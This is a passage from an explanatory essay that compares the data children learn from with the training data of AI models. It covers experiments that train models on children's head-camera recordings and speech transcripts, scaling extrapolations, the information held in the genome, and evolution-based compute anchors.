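Patel adds that models still need a lot of data for each new skill after pretraining. Developers hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. But Frank points out that large models can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without further training. V4-Pro can take in a million tokens at once, about as many words as an average child hears in five weeks, so a developer could give it the manual for a new programming language.

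Frank offers three possible explanations for children's efficiency, and they could all be true. The first is that babies may be born with some understanding of objects, people and events, or with brains that acquire it quickly. In that case, babies start with part of what a model has to learn from data.

His second explanation is that children learn through several senses at once. A child who hears "cup" while holding one can connect the word to its shape, weight and use. Blind children learn language too, so sight can't be essential, but touch and sound could supply much of the same information.

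The third is social interaction. Adults simplify what they say to children and respond to what the children do. Children also look for things to learn from, by crawling towards new toys or pointing at what interests them, according to Lancaster University. Being able to choose what to learn from can greatly reduce the data needed. In a guessing game with a million possible answers, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough, because each one halves the possibilities. Guessing the answers one at a time would take about 500,000 guesses on average.

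These explanations are hard to separate by comparing a child with a commercial model, because the two differ in all three ways as well as in the amount of data. Frank recommends giving different learning programs the same human-sized dataset, so that any difference in results must come from the programs. He also warns that even the best program might fail if the data lacks the kind of conversation children have about things in front of them.

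## Testing the estimate by training models on childhood-sized data

Researchers have begun training models on recordings of what children saw and heard, which is roughly the experiment Frank recommended in 2023. If a childhood's data is enough for a generic learner (one without built-in knowledge of objects, people or language), a model trained on that data should come close to a child's abilities.

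If a model learns an ability from this data, the data contains enough information for that ability, even if children acquire it in some other way. A failure is harder to interpret. The child learned from the same experience, so the model's failure on the recordings doesn't show that the experience held too little information. The camera may have missed something important or recorded too little of the child's life, the model may learn badly, or the child may have been born with something the model lacks. The most informative studies change one of these factors and keep the others fixed.

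Two collections provide most of the recordings. SAYCam contains 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras that three children, called S, A and Y, wore for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 31 months. BabyView is newer and still growing, and its first release of 2026 has 2,701 hours from 51 children, equivalent to about eight months of one child's waking life. The video in these tests falls far short of the 88,000 waking hours of a childhood.

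### Learning to see from one child's video

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained vision models on 194 hours of video from child S, about 2% of the time S was awake over the two years of recording. Their most successful method, DINO, needs no labels. It makes differently cropped and recoloured copies of a frame and trains a network to produce the same output for all of them, so the network has to detect what the copies share, such as the shape of a cup.

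Orhan and Lake then froze the network and tested how useful its descriptions were for nine tasks, including naming objects, recognising places and marking out objects in a picture. They compared it with the same kind of network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Training data | Average score, as a share of the ImageNet network's |
|---|---|
| Child S, 194 hours | 70% |
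| Child A, 141 hours | 67% |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 65% |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70% |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 66% |
| YouTube clips, 200 hours | 75% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 70% |
| No training | 19% |

An untrained network scores 19%. Measured from that baseline, training on the video from S gives about 63% of the improvement that training on ImageNet gives, which is a large share for less than three weeks of waking life. But adding the other two children's video more than doubles the data and barely changes the score, so more video of the same kind may not close the remaining gap.

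The networks trained on S also had weaknesses. They attended more to the background than the ImageNet network did. When Orhan and Lake trained another model on the same video and gave it the top half of a picture to complete, it usually matched the colours and rough outline of an object, but couldn't draw convincing legs on a dog. They suggest that a network may need to see objects against many backgrounds before it can separate the two, but a toddler who spends most of the week in the same few rooms sees few.

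These networks treated each frame as a separate picture. Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, used the same 194 hours but trained a model to fill in the hidden 90% of four-second clips. It recognised objects more accurately than a model trained on single frames from the same video. The order of the frames therefore contains useful information that a count of images leaves out.

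Actions were harder to recognise. After 50 labelled examples of each action, the video model's top five guesses included the right answer 56% of the time for simple actions that a 30-month-old would be expected to understand, compared with 3% by chance. Oddly, it did better, at 64%, on the remaining actions, many of them very specific, such as wringing something wet until water comes out. Orhan and colleagues project that a hundred times as much video would add more than 30 percentage points on this set of actions if the trend from their smaller samples continues.

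### Extrapolating to human-level recognition

Emin Orhan has twice estimated how much video a model would need to recognise objects as well as a person does, and got very different answers. Both times he trained models on samples of different sizes and extrapolated from the results.

The earlier study, *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (Orhan, 2021), used 1,301 hours of films and head-camera video. Orhan's target was 90% accuracy on ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if any of five guesses was right. Two people had scored 88% and 95% after seeing 13 labelled examples of each category, so he gave the models 13 as well. He compared DINO with a method that learns to tell which five-minute stretch of video a frame comes from. The models' extrapolated accuracy curves reached 90% after a million to a billion years of video.

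For the later study, Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, gathered 4,971 hours and varied the size of the model and the sharpness of the images as well as the amount of video. He trained 78 models and fitted this formula to their scores:

**accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃)**

Here n is the amount of video, d is the number of parameters and r is the image resolution. The a's and b's are constants fitted to the results. Because the formula multiplies the three terms, increasing one makes increases in the others more valuable. For example, more video helps a large model working with sharp images much more than a small model working with blurry ones.

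The best model Orhan trained scored 71.4% when given about 26 labelled examples per category. His formula predicts 93.6% if the amount of video, the number of parameters and the resolution all increase fourfold, which would bring the video to about 20,000 hours. Orhan converts this to 2.3 years by counting 24 hours a day, but a child accumulates that many waking hours shortly before turning five.

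| Study and method | Labelled examples per category | Years of round-the-clock video to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, five-minute stretches | 13 | 0.9 million (range 0.2 to 6.7 million) |
| 2021, five-minute stretches | About 26 | 6,400 (900 to 90,900) |
| 2021, five-minute stretches, training only a final layer | All, about 1,300 | 3.9 (1.5 to 13.6) |
| 2021, DINO | 13 | 1.4 billion (30 million to 300 billion) |
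| 2023, everything increased fourfold | 13 | More than 2.3 (predicted score 83.5%) |
| 2023, everything increased fourfold | About 26 | Less than 2.3 (predicted score 93.6%) |

The prediction reaches the human level only with the larger number of labels. Using that number may be fair, since the people in the original experiment had surely already heard the names of many of the objects. But no one knows how many labelled examples a person has effectively had, and in the 2021 study, doubling the number of labels cut the estimate by a factor of 140 for one method and about 600 for the other.

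The formula also has no upper limit, so it predicts more than 100% accuracy if the video, model and resolution grow enough. It must become inaccurate at some point, and we don't know whether that happens before the fourfold increase. Orhan tried two other formulas and got broadly similar results, which is somewhat reassuring.

The video also differs from one child's experience. About three-quarters of it comes from head cameras worn by 923 people during daily activities, and only a tenth comes from SAYCam. Together, those 923 people must have seen a greater variety of homes and objects than one toddler does. Orhan replies that models trained on SAYCam are similar to models trained on the same amount of adult video, which fits the scores in the earlier table, but those models had only about 200 hours each.

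Even so, the two studies show that a model can fail for reasons other than a lack of data. When Orhan used only the smallest model and lowest resolution from his 2023 study and increased just the amount of video, he again got estimates of 1 million to 100 million years. These estimates were so high mainly because the models were small and the images were low-resolution, and the video may have been adequate.

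People score 72.3% on a harder test of sketches, silhouettes and other distorted pictures. With everything increased 25-fold, Orhan's formula predicts a score of 70.6%, which he counts as human-level. That would take about 124,000 hours of video, or 1.4 childhoods. A person reaches that many waking hours at about age 24.

### How many images children need

Children can recognise distorted pictures long before that. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, then pointed to one of 16 icons, such as a bear, a boat or a clock. Some pictures were covered in black and white specks, and others were warped.

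The four- to six-year-olds made more mistakes than adults even on clear pictures, partly because they didn't know some of the objects well. They recognised only 36% of the clocks, for example, while adults recognised 97%. But distortion reduced their accuracy by nearly the same proportion as adults'. So by about the age of five, children had most of an adult's ability to cope with distorted images.

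To compare this with a model's training set, Huber and colleagues had to decide how many images a child has seen. They started with fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point, which happen about 2.56 times a second in this age group. A child who looks at the same toy for ten seconds doesn't really see 25 new images, so they also made lower estimates. The counts below are based on about 21,000 waking hours by the fifth birthday.

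| If a new image arrives every | Images seen by age five |
|---|---|
| Fixation | 195 million |
| Second | 76 million |
| Eight seconds | 9.5 million |
| Minute | 1.3 million |

SWAG, the model closest to teenagers aged 13 to 15, had trained on 3.6 billion pictures twice, for a total of 7.2 billion views. It recognised 64% of the more heavily distorted pictures, compared with 66% for the teenagers. Even if every fixation counts as a new image, the teenagers had seen only about 779 million, so the model needed roughly ten times as many. If the teenagers are counted as seeing one new image a second, the ratio is about 30.

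The gap is smaller for BiT-M, a model about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old. It trained on 14 million photographs, about as many images as a child of that age would have seen at one new image every eight seconds. But BiT-M went through its photographs many times, and when Huber and colleagues counted every pass, it too had used far more images than a child. Their finding that children need less data than these models is convincing, though the size of the advantage depends on how one counts repeated images.

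The models may also reach scores similar to children's in a different way. Huber and colleagues used pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When the youngest children chose either the shape or the texture answer, they chose shape 88% of the time. The models relied much more on texture. If a preference for shape makes recognition robust, children may need less data because they learn different things from the same kind of picture.

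### Connecting words with pictures

A toddler has to learn both to recognise a cup and that people call it "cup". In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested whether a model could learn such connections between words and objects from recordings of child S. They used 61 hours of video, recorded when the child was between 6 and 25 months old, with 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances (PsyPost, 2024). That was about 1% of the child's waking hours, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Learns Language Like a Child*.

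The model contained one network for images and another for words, and each turned its input into a list of numbers. Training made the lists more alike if a frame and an utterance had occurred together, and less alike if they hadn't. If people often said "ball" when a ball was in view, the list for the word would gradually grow more like the list for the object. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning, because the learner can work out what a word means by combining evidence from many occasions.

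Vong's team then gave the model a word and four frames from the child's own recordings. It picked the matching frame 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It also matched some words to photographs of objects it had never seen. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) describes a follow-up that used transcription software to get seven times as much data from all three SAYCam children. The result held up, although accuracy varied from child to child.

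These experiments are good evidence that a simple learner can pick up some concrete nouns from a small part of a toddler's experience. They are weaker evidence about language as a whole, as the *EgoBabyVLM* challenge (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) has since shown. Entrants may train their models only on 863 hours of BabyView video, and can't start with a vision network trained on internet pictures or a language model trained on other text. The main test covers common and rare nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction, and guessing scores 50%.

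Lin and colleagues' two models scored 53.6% and 50.5%, so they had learned almost nothing that the test could detect. Off-the-shelf models trained on web-scale data scored between 79% and 93%. Combining pictures with words did not make the BabyView models better at vision or language separately, although one might expect it to if learning through several senses automatically helps.

The organisers suspected that the poor match between speech and pictures in BabyView was lowering the scores. A parent may talk about lunch while the child looks at a sock. To test this, they trained the same two designs on a similar amount of captioned photographs, which raised the scores to 66.5% and 61.9%. They then shuffled the captions on a growing share of the photographs. The better design still scored 61.2% with three-quarters of the captions shuffled, but fell to 48.8% when all were.

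Mismatches between words and pictures clearly harm learning. But a model can tolerate many wrong captions when the rest describe clear photographs, so BabyView's pictures are probably part of the problem too, with their blurred, cluttered or partly hidden objects.

In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems. They trained models to connect words with pictures using 2,441 hours of BabyView from 48 children. One version used a vision network trained on about 1.7 billion internet images, and the other used one trained only on BabyView. The models were tested on matching the names of 60 common objects to photographs, with four photographs to choose from each time.

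With internet-trained vision, the best model scored 81.6%. Models with vision learned from the children's video scored far lower, though still above the 25% expected from guessing. Both versions learned the words from the same speech and video, so the recordings must contain enough information to learn most of these words. The weaker models lacked the ability to interpret cluttered scenes. Both kinds of vision could sort the clean test photographs almost perfectly, and the difference appeared only when the models had to learn words from the children's everyday surroundings.

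The 81.6% therefore came from training on far more data than a young child gets. If a two-year-old fixates at the same rate as four- to six-year-olds, 1.7 billion images is more than 20 times as many as the two-year-old has seen. Children either learn to see well from less data or are born with some of that ability.

Frank and colleagues also used an AI model to classify whether each utterance referred to something in view. About 10% did, or 16% after correcting for the AI model's mistakes. Training on only those cases raised the score to 88.8%. The other nine-tenths of the paired data therefore made the trained model worse at learning the names of things, but including it made the model's judgments of which words are related more like an adult's.

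By their first birthday, children have been awake for more hours than the hours of data the models trained on, yet they recognise few of the names of the 60 objects. They then learn quickly and overtake the models during their second year. On a harder vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, the best model scored only 48%, partly because many of the words never appeared in its training data.

### Learning language from a child's supply of words

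Text is easier to supply in realistic amounts. Besides the limit of 100 million words, the BabyLM challenges have a smaller one of 10 million, a little over a year's worth for an average child. One successful entry, GPT-BERT, trains a single network both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones.

The amount of text is realistic, but its content is less so because it mixes speech to children with other kinds of text. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) cites early evidence that models learn less from child-directed speech alone than from the BabyLM mixture. A model that did well in the challenge would show that 100 million words can be enough, but not that the words an ordinary child hears are enough.

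Feng and colleagues trained small language models on real speech, using BabyView transcripts from 20 English-speaking families, first with each family's transcripts separately and then with all of them together. The combined transcripts total only 2.8 million tokens, about four months of the speech around an average child. The table gives the results for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

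| Training data | Tokens | Grammar | Similarity of word meanings | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, on average | 142,000 | 55% | 0.05 | 50% |
| The family with the most data | 726,000 | 58% | 0.04 | 50% |
| All 20 families, reduced to the same size | 734,000 | 57% | 0.04 | 50% |
| All 20 families, everything | 2.8 million | 67% | 0.15 | 50% |

In the grammar test, the model had to give a higher probability to the correct sentence in each pair, and in the world-knowledge test to the more plausible one, so guessing scores 50% on both. The word-meaning scores show how closely the model's measure of word similarity agrees with people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. With more data, grammar scores improved clearly, word-meaning scores improved a little, and world-knowledge scores didn't improve.

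Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home may contain too little about the wider world, which children also learn about from books and outings. That is plausible, but four months of speech is too little to test it, and a transcript omits what the child could see or touch at the time.

To see what happens with more data, they trained the same models on up to 200 million words of conversations between children and adults that GPT-4 made up. Scores on all four tests, including one on inferring the properties of unfamiliar things, improved steadily each time the data grew by the same factor. But GPT-4 had learned from an enormous amount of text, and its conversations may contain facts that rarely come up at home. So the improvement doesn't show that 200 million words of real speech would work as well.

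Projecting from small samples has another weakness, because children speed up as they learn. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used checklists on which parents had marked the words their children could say. The 1,841 children were between 8 and 36 months old and were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. He modelled the chance that a child says a given word as

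**log-odds = ξ + κ log(t ÷ a₀) + log H − δ**

where ξ is the child's baseline efficiency, t is age, a₀ is a reference age, H is a constant for waking hours and δ is the difficulty of the word. The important term is κ, which measures acceleration. If κ is 1, experience at every age counts equally, and the odds of saying a word grow in proportion to age. If κ is higher, later experience counts for more.

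Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, depending on the group of children. If a child has an even chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months, the chance at 22 months would be 52% with a κ of 1 and 73% with a κ of 10.6.

He then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. Their κ was about 1, both during a single model's training and across models trained on increasingly large samples. Their total error also followed the kind of curve found in the Chinchilla study, in which each doubling of the data removes the same share of the remaining avoidable error (about 18% at Chinchilla's value for b). Children, by contrast, removed a growing share as they got older.

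The difference has two likely causes. First, children's brains mature, so a two-year-old remembers more and processes speech faster than a one-year-old. More data wouldn't give a model this advantage. Second, children use the words they already know to learn new ones. A child who understands "eat" and "spoon" may work out "yoghurt" from a single meal. A model might learn to do the same if it were trained differently, though the experiments Frank cites suggest that simply arranging its text from easy to hard doesn't help.

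His data can't separate the two, because children gain experience and their brains develop over the same months. The checklists also record what children say, so learning to pronounce words counts as part of the acceleration. Still, the result makes it risky to use a model's first few million words to judge what a child could learn from the next hundred million.

### Learning from speech, one day at a time

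All these language models learned from text, where someone has already divided the speech into words, whereas a baby has to find the words in continuous sound. The Princeton program handles more of this problem. Raviv and colleagues trained a separate copy of it on the speech each child heard in the First 1,000 Days recordings. Each copy started with no knowledge of language and received the speech in the order the child had heard it.

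Most models train on shuffled data, which mixes early and late examples. A program that learns one day at a time can lose what it learned last month while adjusting to today's speech. Replaying older speech protects against this. It also affects whether the data seems sufficient. If the researchers had stopped after one pass instead of 25 to 30, they might have wrongly concluded that a child hears too little speech to learn from.

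*Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) applies the same idea to video. It trains a program on 221 hours of child S's recordings, and the program stores past examples to review.

An important limitation of the Princeton result is that the program learned from speech a computer had generated from the transcripts, rather than from the original sound. This removed kitchen noise and half-heard remarks from the next room. Transcription software had also already identified the words, which is part of what a baby has to learn to do. Such software is typically trained on far more speech than any child hears, so some of that training may have helped the program indirectly. The experiment therefore tested learning from a cleaned-up version of what a child hears, and learning from the original sound may be much harder.

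### What the recordings leave out

A recording contains only the results of a child's choices. When a toddler turns a cup over to look at the bottom, the camera records the bottom of the cup, but not her wish to see it, the movement she made, or how the cup felt in her hand. A model trained on the video gets the same next frame whatever it predicts, so it can never test a prediction by acting.

Where a child looks may also matter. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) used head-camera and eye-tracking recordings from 38 toddlers playing with their caregivers. It compared models trained on the part of each frame the toddler was looking at with models trained on parts chosen at random or always taken from the same place. The toddlers' own gaze helped the models learn about objects. SAYCam's video doesn't include eye tracking, so models trained on it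 have to work with the whole frame.

The recordings include some social responses, but people are responding to the child, not to the model. If a child points at a tractor and calls it a car, her father may say "no, that's a tractor". The correction helps her because she has just made that mistake. A model trained on the recording may have made a different mistake or none. Lin and colleagues list gaze, pointing and the effects of actions among the cues that future models should use to work out what people are talking about.

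Researchers could add some of the missing experience by fitting children with more sensors, or by letting a model control a robot in a home. But a robot that moves differently from the child will record different things, and adults will respond to it differently. So the more a test lets the learner act as a child does, the harder it is to compare different learners on the same data.

The tests also cover only the names of objects, simple actions, basic grammar and a little everyday knowledge. SAYCam ends before the children turn three, and the transcripts in *Baby Scale* stop at 36 months. A model could match a toddler on all of these tests without being able to plan a journey, do arithmetic or understand why a friend is upset. Those abilities develop over another 15 years of experience, including thousands of hours of school.

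## One life or very many

People give three reasons why even a complete recording of one childhood might be too little data to train a general intelligence. The first is that evolution has already trained the human brain on the lives of countless ancestors, so childhood would be only the last stage of a person's training. The second is that a machine lacks the brain's built-in tendencies, so it needs more examples to learn the same things. The third is that a single life covers too little, since nobody practises every trade.

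Each of these claims needs its own evidence. The evidence for what evolution has passed on is how much a genome can hold and what newborn animals can do. To test whether machines need more examples, researchers have to give a machine and an animal the same experience. Whether one life covers enough depends on how much different lives have in common.

### Evolution as earlier training

*The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) separates what a being learns in its own lifetime from what its species has learned over generations and passes on through the genome. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most of what animals do comes from the genome. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours of birth, before either has had time to learn much from experience.

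His best evidence comes from deer mice, because it separates inheritance from upbringing. Some closely related species dig very different burrows, and a pup raised by a mother of another species still grows up to dig the kind of burrow its biological parents dug.

Zador also considers how little labelled data a child receives. Developers trained one program on more than ten million pairs of questions and answers about pictures. A baby is awake for about 14 million seconds in her first year, so to match the program she would have to ask a question and get an answer almost every second. Children must therefore learn mostly without labels. Many animals manage well after a million seconds of life (less than 12 days), so Zador doubts that the common explanation, that the brain has a very powerful method of learning from unlabelled data, is complete.

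He describes two nested processes of learning. Evolution adjusts the brain's design over generations, and each animal learns within its own life. An artificial network usually starts with random connections, so its training has to substitute for both processes. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, similarly contrast brains, whose innate structures let them learn from a few examples, with networks, which need far more data than any animal gets.

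If this is right, a comparison of a model's training set with one childhood is biased against the model, because it leaves out what the child's ancestors contributed. Multiplying the data in one life by the number of ancestors, which Zador puts in the quadrillions, would not correct the comparison, because what the ancestors saw and heard never reached their descendants.

Zador likens evolution to reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. An animal's eyes may take in terabytes, but natural selection responds only to how well the animal reproduces. Even if an animal were equally likely to have any number of offspring from 0 to 15, that number would carry only four bits. Turing made a similar point about pupils taught only by reward and punishment. A quadrillion lives therefore gave evolution an enormous number of trials of different designs, but far less information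 than a quadrillion lives' worth of video would contain.

### What a genome can hold

The size of the genome also limits what evolution can pass on. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four kinds, so each carries at most 2 bits, and the whole genome holds at most 750 megabytes. Zador rounds this up to a gigabyte.

A full wiring diagram of the brain would be far bigger. Zador assumes 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out the neuron at the far end of a connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so the total is

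**10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes**

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every nucleotide were used to describe the brain. The estimate also leaves out the strength of each connection. A nematode worm has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome can specify nearly all of them, but a human genome can only contain rules for growing a brain. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size.

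A baby can't inherit a trained brain the way a developer can copy a trained network. In the discussion of *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, one commenter asked whether the estimate should include millions of brains' worth of evolutionary "pre-training". Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, replied that evolution is more like a search over designs, trying out different network layouts, learning speeds and rewards, and that each brain then has to learn for itself.

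Byrnes gave the example of a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. Once it can detect a cup's handle in one corner, it can detect one anywhere. A network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer has to learn to detect the handle separately at each position. The convolutional design greatly reduces the data needed for training, yet it can be chosen without training the network on any pictures. The other side eventually conceded that evolution does not supply connection strengths that already work.

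Byrnes develops this view in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026. He proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex (the folded outer layer), at first produces signals no more useful than random ones. The genome supplies this part with rules for learning, a large-scale wiring plan and settings such as how fast each area learns. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which lie deeper, contain circuits that work from birth. In mice, one brainstem circuit detects birds overhead and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run.

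Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the related idea that evolution may have built many specific goals into the brain, each of which would train a different part of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. An innate goal can take far less information to describe than the skill it produces. For example, Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches able to recognize a good song but unable to sing one, and learns to sing by trial and error.

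Byrnes and Zador agree about the limits of the genome, and both think animals have innate behaviour. They differ mainly over how much of the brain is useful before it has learned anything, and Byrnes isn't sure how many neuroscientists share his view. Studying newborns should help settle the disagreement, but it is hard. Researchers still dispute whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, and by three months a baby has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn.

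The genome is too small to hold a copy of the adult's connections, but it could still hold innate knowledge. Landauer estimated that everything a person remembers comes to a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, which would fit in the genome six times over. Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for language, 1.5 megabytes, would take up a five-hundredth of it. The genome therefore has room for English, but we know babies aren't born knowing it because they don't understand it, and because babies from any background learn whatever language they grow up with.

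Researchers have also compressed the connections of artificial neural networks by several orders of magnitude. Without further training, the resulting networks performed nearly as well as fully trained ones. So a genome could in principle encode some trained ability in compressed form, as it seems to do for burrowing in mice.

The brain might also get some training before birth. Waves of activity sweep across the retina before an animal first sees, and some neuroscientists think they work like artificial training data, preparing the visual areas for real images. Byrnes suspects these waves speed up development by only a few days. Newborns still have to learn language and reasoning, and nearly all the data for that comes after birth.

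### Whether engineers must repeat evolution

If evolution's main contribution was a design, people might be able to produce an equally good one without data from billions of lives. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the genome to the code of a learning program, and evolution to the engineers who write it. Childhood corresponds to running the program on data, and an adult corresponds to the trained model.

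He points out that the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds without breeding generations of flying machines. He also argues that learning methods are especially suited to human design. An automatic search has to test a huge number of candidates, which is practical when each test is quick, as it is for a program that labels pictures, but testing a learning method can take weeks on a supercomputer. A good learning method may also depend on a few simple principles, such as that things seen once are likely to appear again, whereas a program that recognises trucks has to capture many details of their shapes and colours.

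This is a good argument that a machine need not repeat evolution, but it doesn't show that one life of data would be enough for the machines people can build now. Evolution took an enormous number of trials to find its design, and nobody yet knows how to reproduce it. A machine with a less suitable design may need many lives of data to compensate.

### Cotra's two anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast when AI would transform the world. She used both a single lifetime and the whole of evolution as "anchors", or rough guides to how much computation training such an AI might take. She measured this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

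| | Lifetime anchor | Evolution anchor |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Computation by one brain from birth to age 30 | Computation by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past |
| Main assumptions | 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 10⁹ seconds | About 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each computing as fast as a nematode on average |
| Basic result | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| Adjustment | Multiplied by about 1,000, because machines may be less efficient than brains | None in the basic figure |
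| Weight in her forecast | 5% | 10% |

The lifetime figures come from Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, and the evolution figures from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. If evolution took a billion years, the evolution anchor is about 3,000 operations a second for each ancestor, or less than one operation a second for every two connections in a nematode's nervous system. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* reviews criticisms of the original anchor and sets out an alternative based on thermodynamics, which puts the upper limit for evolution at 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure.

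Both anchors estimate computation, not data. Cotra's method treats computation as a key bottleneck on progress, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends. Computation and data can change independently. Replaying the same recordings adds computation but no data, and a model ten times larger needs about ten times as much computation to process them once. The lifetime anchor also counts hours of sleep, which makes sense for computation because the brain stays active at night.

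The ratio of the evolution anchor to the lifetime anchor, about 10¹⁷, compares the computation of worm-like animals with that of human brains, so it doesn't show that evolution provided 10¹⁷ lifetimes of data. A nematode takes in almost no sensory data compared with a child, and none of it enters the genome.

Data does affect the lifetime anchor indirectly. Cotra multiplied by 1,000 partly because many models already needed orders of magnitude more data than a person gets in a lifetime. Byrnes replies that a machine using the brain's learning method would presumably learn from as little data as a brain does. He explicitly assumes that such a method exists, that people can understand it, and that it differs fundamentally from today's neural networks. Someone who expects future AI to be built from today's networks has no reason to accept his conclusion.

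Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because it implied that companies could already have afforded to train a transformative AI. She estimated that 10²⁴ FLOP, the basic lifetime figure, cost about $10 million in 2019. Google later trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to CeSIA, but PaLM was far from matching an adult. So a lifetime's worth of computation isn't enough by itself. Byrnes would say that it also takes the right learning method, which nobody has invented yet.

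How much a brain computes is also uncertain. *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk published by CBMM, an MIT research centre, assumes one operation per connection every millisecond and gets about 10²⁷ FLOP in a lifetime, a thousand times Cotra's basic figure. The speaker doubts that artificial intelligence needs this much computation and says it isn't sufficient.

### Learning without human priors

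Even if evolution gave people only useful tendencies, such as expecting objects to keep existing when they are out of sight, a machine without those tendencies might still need far more than one life of data. Zador illustrates the problem with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next because they look for a simple rule. A curve with five adjustable parameters can pass through all four points and then predict 42. A learner that considers such curves needs more data to rule them out, while one that considers only straight lines needs just two points.

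Every learner needs such assumptions. Zador cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that every learning method does badly on some kinds of data. So the useful question is how much data the brain's particular assumptions save in the world people live in.

One estimate of the data needed starts from the size of the brain. Chinchilla, a language model from a 2022 study of scaling, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often use that ratio as a rule of thumb. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections counts as a parameter, a model of the same size would need 2 quadrillion tokens. The number of childhoods this equals depends on how one converts experience into tokens.

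| What counts as a token | Tokens in one childhood | Childhoods needed |
|---|---|---|
| A token of speech heard | 174 million | 11 million |
| 640 tokens per second of video | 200 billion | 10,000 |
| Every 4 bytes in both optic nerves, at LeCun's later rate | 158 trillion | 13 |
| Every 4 bytes at the light receptors | 10 quadrillion | 0.2 |

Counting at the optic nerve can therefore easily give an estimate of about ten lifetimes, or almost any other number. Four bytes can hold most of a word of text, but from the optic nerve they may convey only that a patch of wall is still white.

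The rule of thumb is also a way to minimize computation. It balances model size against the amount of data to reach a given level of performance, so it doesn't give the least data a model of that size could learn from. Under the Chinchilla formula, a larger model needs fewer tokens than a smaller one to reach the same loss. Larger models get more data under the rule because training them on less would waste computation, and the trade-offs in evolution may have been quite different.

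Extending the rule to the size of a brain is also risky, because it assumes that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same for a model 1,400 times larger than Chinchilla. With the exponents given earlier, 0.34 and 0.28, the best ratio would rise to about 95 tokens per parameter, and the optic nerve estimate would rise from 13 childhoods to 60. It is also unclear whether one connection in the brain is equivalent to one parameter. The estimate of ten lifetimes looks plausible but has very little support.

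### Chicks and vision models

Comparing an animal with a machine is more informative when both are given the same things to see. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood did this in their 2023 study *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* They used newly hatched chicks because researchers can control everything a chick sees from its first day, which nobody could do with a baby.

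Each chick lived in a bare chamber where the only object was a virtual one on a screen. Chicks imprint on the first conspicuous object they see and try to stay near it, as they would with their mother. The researchers could therefore test a chick by showing it the familiar object from new angles alongside an unfamiliar one, and recording which it stayed close to. Chicks can recognise the object from angles they have never seen.

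The researchers then built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and moved a simulated animal around it, recording what it would have seen. They used these images to train vision transformers, which are related to the networks in language models and have fewer built-in assumptions about pictures than convolutional networks. The models learned without labels, by treating images that came close together in time as views of the same thing.

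The trained models could also recognise the object from new angles. So a fairly general learner needed no more visual experience than a chick to learn this skill, even though the chick was the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. This is direct evidence against the idea that artificial networks always need far more data than animals.

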